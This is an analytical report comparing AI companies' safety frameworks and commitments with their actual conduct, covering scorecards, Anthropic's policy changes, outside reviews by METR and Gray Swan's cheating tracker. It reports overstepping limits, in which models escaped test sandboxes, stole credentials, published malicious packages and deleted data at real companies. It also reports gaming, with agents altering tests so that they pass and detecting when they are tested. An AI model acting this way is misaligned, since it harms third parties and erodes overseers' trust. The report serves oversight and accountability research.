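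G42 and Anthropic made the firmest promises of outside review, but Anthropic's 2025 policy limited its roughly annual review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report without judging whether its conclusion was right. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. None of the frameworks guarantees that the public would see an unfavourable outside report, which would be among the most informative documents a company could publish.

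### Whether the graders agree

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a second set of grades. Its summer *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts each graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

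For safety frameworks, the institute gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. SaferAI ranked the companies in the same order, except that it put Meta above Google DeepMind. It cites Meta's detailed threat scenarios and Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary wording. The institute's experts also praised Meta's threat scenarios, but considered its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that looks beyond frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

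The similar order is weaker confirmation than it seems because these groups are not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on evidence that SaferAI provided, though its own experts chose the grades. SaferAI's criteria come from a paper whose lead author is Siméon Campos of SaferAI. The Oxford-led comparison with international standards has 23 authors, including Campos and two other SaferAI staff. The groups may well be right about the frameworks despite these ties.

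They also differ greatly in how generous they are. Anthropic's B− gives a much better impression of its framework than its 34% does, even allowing for the institute having graded a later version. The institute's letters aren't purely grades for a document. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D− without having published a framework, because the institute's experts gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which did publish one, finished only one step higher. The index is also inconsistent about OpenAI's overall grade, which is based on a score of 2.28 and appears as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

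The experts' comments are more useful than the letter grades, and they support SaferAI's main findings. The experts objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the leaders' wishes. They also found that companies still rarely set numerical thresholds.

### What the marks can't measure

Both sets of marks mainly measure what companies have written. SaferAI gives credit for having a threshold, but it can't tell whether the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would reach the public before crossing it. It also can't tell whether an auditor is competent or whether anyone follows the policy. By this method, Uber's safety policy would have scored well for banning phones before the Tempe crash, although the company hardly enforced the ban. A company with careful staff and a short framework,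 meanwhile, would score badly. SaferAI replies that companies should document these practices publicly. That is a fair demand if the purpose is accountability, but it means a low score is stronger evidence that a company isn't open than that it is unsafe.

The choice of benchmark also lowers the scores. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational because older industries took decades to develop the practices behind them. Those practices don't cover everything that matters for AI. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks have several useful features that general risk standards lack or rarely include, such as early-warning tests that trigger a deeper examination, stress tests by outsiders, and staged model releases. Scoring frameworks only by how closely they resemble a standard from ISO, the main international standards body, would miss some of their best features. ISO also reviews its standards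 only every five years, a long time in AI development.

Some of the graders have interests of their own. SaferAI ranked G42's framework third after helping to write it, a role it disclosed. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That indicator affects the overall grade but not the framework grade. One of the institute's seven experts founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Readers who don't share these views can still use SaferAI's work. It published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, with quotations from the frameworks, so anyone can look up a passage and mark it differently, which isn't possible with the institute's confidential grades.

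The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced it in February 2026 and includes a section on external review of risk reports. The company has revised the policy again since. Other companies have also revised their frameworks, sometimes to promise less. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the 2025 scores are best read as a record of what companies were willing to promise at the time.

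### When vagueness is honest

Companies can reply that the evidence doesn't support precise promises. Aviation regulators can set a limit per billion flight hours because aircraft have flown for that long and investigators have studied the crashes. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends describing thresholds in words because this offers "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. A company would mislead readers more by inventing a probability to satisfy a grader than by admitting it had no reliable estimate.

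SaferAI's figures give this argument some support. Even the imaginary company with the best marks scores only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the group that includes risk tolerances and thresholds. If none of the twelve companies does this well, a good method may not exist yet. The median mark for measures against losing control of a model is 6%, and how to prevent that loss is still an open research problem. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as exploratory and illustrative, so it doesn't attach limits on acceptable risk to them. SaferAI counted this against Google DeepMind, although the company was being clear about what it does not know.

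Scientific uncertainty is a much weaker defence for gaps in governance and simple procedures. It doesn't explain why a company has no internal audit, or why it leaves out how often it will repeat its tests. Nor does it prevent a company from explaining each change to its framework, as Anthropic did at length for version 3.0. SaferAI suggests that frameworks can either help companies learn or let outsiders hold them to account, and that the current ones are better suited to learning. A framework can do both if the company is precise about the parts it controls. Even a company that can't yet measure how likely a model is to deceive its developers can name the person who will decide whether to release the model, and give a date for its next report on the problem.

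## AI companies' conduct compared with what they published

The scores for AI frameworks cover only what companies wrote. Outsiders can check what companies did in a few cases, because some promises had dates, some companies keep old versions of their policies, and in the summer of 2026 several developers had to explain why their models had broken into real companies' computers.

A gap between a policy and later conduct can mean that the company broke a commitment, that it changed the commitment before acting, or that it had worded the commitment too loosely for any conduct to break it. These cases need different remedies, though critics often call all of them broken promises. For example, a penalty might deter a company from breaking a clear commitment, but it can't fix a vague one.

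### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish a framework. The list of signatories is public, so anyone can see who has published nothing, whereas outsiders have to guess which vehicle developers could have written a self-assessment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, gave this picture in December 2025:

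| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

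Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, all among the original sixteen signatories, clearly broke their commitment. Ten months after the deadline, they had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised. 01.AI and Minimax signed later and had less time. Among the companies that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were early, and several others published in the week of the summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August 2025.

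A company could also publish its framework on time but leave out the promised thresholds and stopping conditions. METR's comparison of the frameworks allows a rough check. Cohere and Naver have no capability thresholds, and Amazon and xAI give no conditions for halting development. Six of the original sixteen companies have capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This test may be a little too strict, because a company can define an intolerable risk without referring to a model's capabilities.

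### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders "red-team" its models, or try to make them misbehave. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

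The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because the best score was 66.7%, and the average would have been 20.8% even if all five remaining companies had reached it.

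A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and it would have a good reason not to, since the details might help someone steal them. The zeros mean that an outsider could not tell whether most of these companies had kept a public promise.

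Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them, but half of the sixteen earned the points automatically because they don't make models that produce either. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed the indicator for reporting its model's limitations.

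Other commitments were too vague to break. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what that required. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta therefore earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues came to doubt whether commitments this general mean anything.

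The scope of the promises was also narrow. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so a company that never built such a model had promised nothing about the products it sold. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because a company might have tested its models in the same way without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, stating what they did for each one and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise.

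### Models released ahead of their system cards

These promises left room for late or missing system cards, as three launches in 2025 show. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling this first release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4, and it published a model card about six weeks later.

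It is hard to call any of these a clear breach of the White House commitments. xAI had not signed them. OpenAI and Google had, but the commitment to public reporting set no deadline and did not specify whether an "experimental" model that anyone can use counts as released. OpenAI's explanation may be correct, since the commitments covered only the most powerful models, but OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was not one of them.

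The delay still matters because people decide whether to use a model, or to build a product on it, in the first weeks after launch, and a system card published later can't inform that decision. A company could remove the doubt by promising to publish the system card no later than the day anyone outside the company can first use the model.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic has revised its framework more openly than most companies, so its changes are the easiest to study. Four of them concern how often it tests, how secure its models are, when it would pause, and what counts as dangerous progress in automating research. The wording comes from Anthropic's own log and from GovAI's comparison:

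| Date | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Time between rounds of tests | 3 months | 6 months |
| May 2025 | Insiders whom the security standard need not stop | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders |
| February 2026 | Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | No such promise |
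| February 2026 | Threshold for automating AI research | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" |

Anthropic made the first change after a breach. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, it acknowledged that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. It explained that the extra days had produced better tests, and it doubled the interval to avoid rushed ones. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic judged that it had posed minimal risk. More worryingly, Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. An outsider could not have discovered either problem without the company's records.

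The security change concerned ASL-3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic requires for its more capable models, including measures against theft of the model weights. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but the company narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into force. A reader who knew only the older version would have overestimated the protection against a dishonest employee.

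The 2026 rewrite, Version 3.0, went much further. Anthropic had written in an early version of the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind its models. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic also would have required itself to protect against theft by hostile states at higher levels of capability, but the new version made this a recommendation for the whole industry instead.

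Anthropic also explained that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

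GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive applies to any company that judges its own models against thresholds with such consequences.

Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, but announced that it had not. Two weeks later, it made the last change in the table, replacing that threshold with a description it had previously used for the next level up. It also dropped the written case about risks that crossing the old threshold would have triggered, and now only recommends something similar to the industry. Anthropic may well have been right that the old threshold was badly drawn, but readers who had been tracking how close its models were to that threshold lost it just as it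 became relevant.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause is disputed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. The written promise always had an exception, at first only for an "extreme emergency" and, from the second version, if competitors had weaker safeguards. GovAI's analysis describes no model that Anthropic released when the old policy would have required it to pause. On that evidence, Anthropic changed its commitment rather than breaking it. However, GovAI also reports that many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

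The Seoul commitments may provide a clearer test. GovAI points out that under the new policy Anthropic could publish a risk report finding unacceptably high risk and still justify releasing the model. As the law firm Freshfields summarizes it, the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model has no exception for what competitors do.

### Why a log of changes matters

A reader of Anthropic's current policy would not know, without the old text, that the company had promised to pause. They also could not tell whether a company had met its original standard or lowered it to match its conduct. Anthropic keeps its old versions online with their dates and supplies copies with the changes marked for several of them. As of late May 2026, its page listed no marked copy for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, so readers had to compare the texts themselves or rely on someone else's comparison.

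The log also records changes that make the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to ask for outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

A company that publishes a log of its changes and lapses can look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic's three-day delay is public because Anthropic recorded it, while a company that edits its framework without keeping the old text will appear never to have changed it. Ranking companies by the number of changes or lapses readers can find can therefore mislead. The comparison would be fairer if someone outside each company kept dated copies of its framework.

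Version 3.0 also moved some of Anthropic's aims into a separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose goals the company describes as public but not as "hard commitments". By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Readers can learn from this that the projects have begun, but not whether they have made any model harder to steal. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

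### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Other developers soon reported break-ins of their own:

| Developer | What its models did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
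| Anthropic | Entered outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic's own reports, on 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | Exploited a weakness in another company's service | A statement by Meta on 5 August, and press reports |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems in May | A newspaper report, which Google confirmed on 18 September |

In each of these cases, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testing firm Irregular had built or run the exercises. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they attacked real systems.

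Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one incident in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

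Anthropic found these three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had reached the internet, so this figure does not show how often Claude attacks real systems when it gets online by mistake. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

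Victims could not be relied on to report these intrusions. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed. Police reports can reveal a crash that a vehicle company leaves out, but there may be no outside record of an intrusion like these.

Press reports supplied some of what the companies left out. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta's statement mentioned a security weakness in a third party's service, while the news site The Information named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google confirmed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Irregular said it had notified the developers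 in late July, about seven weeks earlier. Google had told the affected companies but had not informed readers of its safety documents.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that this case had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

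### An explanation that changed

Anthropic's first report called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it. Six weeks later, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it should not have relied on what a model had written to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

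Anthropic based the new conclusion on experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after Anthropic reran that incident, because the model continued its attack in most runs.

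The September report also states that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report had not mentioned. Anthropic had warned in July that its account was provisional, and it publicly corrected it without waiting for METR's findings. Even so, someone who read only the July report would have formed too favourable a view of the models. Companies usually know least about an incident when they publish their first account of it, so it is worth requiring them to update that account, as NHTSA does for some facts in vehicle crash reports.

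### Whether the documents gave any warning

A reader of the frameworks would not have expected these events. According to METR, the cyber risk they usually describe is a model helping malicious people carry out attacks. Here nobody had malicious intentions, and the attacks arose from the developers' own safety tests. None of the nine elements METR found across the frameworks covers isolating test environments. Anthropic's policy gave even less warning, because version 3.0 had removed its references to cyber operations. Google DeepMind's framework does cover misaligned models, but only in exploratory terms.

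Anthropic's system cards came closer, because they had described milder forms of the same behaviour. One model recklessly searched for users' credentials, and another talked itself into fixing prices in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical. A careful reader could have expected a Claude model to make excuses for continuing with a task, but not to do so while attacking a real company. Anthropic did not foresee this either, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

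The incidents are therefore weak evidence that any company broke its framework. A developer could follow every element on METR's list and still connect a hacking exercise to the internet by mistake. The main flaw in the frameworks here is that they don't cover this kind of mistake.

Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that a simulation may not predict what a model would do on real systems. But if the company repeats the test and publishes the result in each new system card, readers will be able to see whether the figure is falling.

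## What outside testers and reviewers of AI companies have found

Readers of a system card have to trust the developer's test results unless someone outside the company can check them. Developers let a few organisations check the results by reading internal records and questioning staff. Other testers run their own experiments on released models, with the same access as any customer.

A reviewer with access to internal records can discover that a company misreported its data, or that it has an unreleased model more capable than anything it sells. But the company decides whether to give the reviewer access and what to show, and the public usually can't repeat the work. An outside tester doesn't need to be invited, and a sceptic can rerun the same test on the same model, though the tester can't see what a company left out of a report or which models its staff already use.

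METR, the research organisation that compared the companies' frameworks, does both kinds of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the "time horizons" of public models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. They found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures show how capable the products are, but not how much they speed up a company's own research when its staff use them. METR needed internal data to estimate that.

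### A miscounted survey answer

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could judge whether the redactions mattered. Anthropic also shared an unredacted copy of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March.

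The review that METR (2026) published in May is the best example of what reviewers can find with internal access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was small, so a single answer could matter, and nobody could have found the mistake from the published summary. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

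METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, since the model's release, no one had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Someone who heard only that an independent reviewer supported the conclusion would not have known that the reviewer found the company's case for it inadequate.

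Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the original, so readers can still see what needed correcting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) acknowledges that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

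### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) highlighted the disclosure of an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that its automatic filters for chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

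The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Anthropic's report a moderately good sign, assuming the company had not left out the worst without saying so. Readers of the public version could not test that assumption.

On automated research, Anthropic again rated the risk "low", but with less confidence. Its models now scored so well on its best tests that the tests could barely measure further improvement. The report also introduced a revised threshold for this risk, based on whether progress had doubled from its rate before AI assistance. Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code its engineers added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company wrote that AI had also sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor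 of 2".

### What METR found with internal data

METR read a private version of the same report. The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

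Both descriptions fit a figure of 1.97, so on that evidence the public sentence was not false. But it fits 1.4 equally well. A reader as sceptical as the apple buyer in Grossman's example would have guessed 1.99, but most readers are not that suspicious.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought the August report understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

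The same day, METR published a broader estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

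Some of the calculation is public. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many standard tests into an index adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the uncertainty in the estimate. With models from all developers included, the ratio falls to 1.4.

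Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with the first Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The scores of newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible, but an outside tester could not have known this because those models had not been released.

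Internal evidence can also be poor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, while METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026.

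That guess affects whether the company meets the threshold. If progress has exactly doubled and AI caused four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The company would then meet a threshold of two only if causes other than AI also count. AI was already helping somewhat in 2024 and 2025, so METR's baseline is faster than a true "pre-AI" rate, and its ratio is smaller than it would be against that rate.

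### What a reader of the public report missed

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic wrote in an amended registration filing for its sale of shares that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such filings. The threshold applies whether a company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the filing does not settle whether METR was right about July.

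| Date | Document | Position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Private version | Just below two, probably a little high, but a figure above two is plausible |
| 5 November | METR's review of the report | 1.97 on one indicator; the July models may already have crossed the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment for October | About twice as fast on well-specified tasks |
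| 10 November | Anthropic's securities filing | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

Readers of the public report would have learned which side of the line Anthropic placed itself on, but not how close to the line its estimate was or that the company thought it might be on the other side. At least in METR's judgement, they would not have been misled about the danger from the July models. Anthropic also built more capable models between August and November, so understatement does not explain the whole difference between those months.

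The public report and the filing were 88 days apart. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it once would have in about six months. Readers of its system cards had some warning. According to Mowshowitz, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, though that is still well below two.

### Access, payment and redactions

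METR worked on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores, training data and figures on staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR received more than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, so it could check Anthropic's interpretation of the scores more easily than the scores themselves.

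Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it gave METR free tokens (free use of its models), which METR spent mostly on analysing the data. METR relies mainly on donations, has never taken funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from developers for research, engineering and evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comfortably meets the financial part of this condition. Whether it meets the operational part is less clear, because it could not do this kind of review without the company's cooperation.

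The terms of publication have changed from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. For the November documents, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

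METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

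Not every outside review is redacted this heavily. Earlier in 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The pace of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than the risks that study covered.

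In October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, shortly after signing a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

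### Gray Swan's cheating tests

Gray Swan, a security start-up, needs no such arrangement for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of its own safety tests, which launched in early December 2026. The tracker measures, among other things, how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) cheat. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might alter the program's tests so that they pass, instead of fixing the fault.

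Gray Swan ran the agents through 25 scenarios and reported how often each one cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The two Google figures are perhaps the most useful to readers of safety frameworks. The two models differ almost eightfold on the same test, so a customer could not have predicted either result from a grade of the company's policy. The tracker also covers companies that don't invite reviewers in, and it gives a figure for each model that the developer would have to explain if its own system card suggested otherwise.

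The gap between 4% and 60% is too large for one unlucky scenario to explain, but smaller differences between models deserve less attention. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a cheating rate of 4%. Fable's 4.1% could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario or from occasional cheating in all of them, and these would call for different precautions. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would measure the cheating rate in each more precisely, but would not show how a model behaves in other scenarios.

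A cheating rate also doesn't measure harm. Altering a test in an exercise is much less serious than falsifying a company's accounts, and a user whose tasks offer few opportunities to cheat will see it less often than Gray Swan did. Because the tracker is public, developers have a reason to train their models to do well on it, which could lower their cheating rates without making the models more honest elsewhere. A security firm may also profit when models look unsafe, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

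Models often detect that they may be in a test, so good behaviour in any test may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists such detection among its own limitations.

### Goodwill and secrecy

Anthropic can end METR's role as a reviewer, which is an obvious weakness, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if nobody mentions it. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It publicly called the case in the February report inadequate, caught a counting error, and then disputed how Anthropic described its own rate of progress. After the first two of these, Anthropic kept working with METR and widened its access.

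But readers see only the reviews that companies allow. If a company can veto publication, a harsh review might never appear, and the published reviews would then look more favourable than the full set. Letting reviewers disclose redactions partly solves this, because readers then know that something is missing. A developer that never invites a reviewer avoids even this disclosure, and may look no worse to the public than one that agreed to a review and got mixed results.

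Companies also have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some of its information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If fast progress is dangerous, that is a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one, but a company worried only about its competitors would redact the same passages.

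As with vehicle crash rates, this argument is weaker for results than for methods. A competitor would probably have gained little from reading "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", and the change would have given the August reader most of the information they missed.

A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's judgement of the evidence that has to stay confidential, without publishing anything. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence without the company's consent, but they would need staff able to interpret it. METR reports that even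 its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to weigh it.

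## What AI disclosure laws require and what they have made checkable

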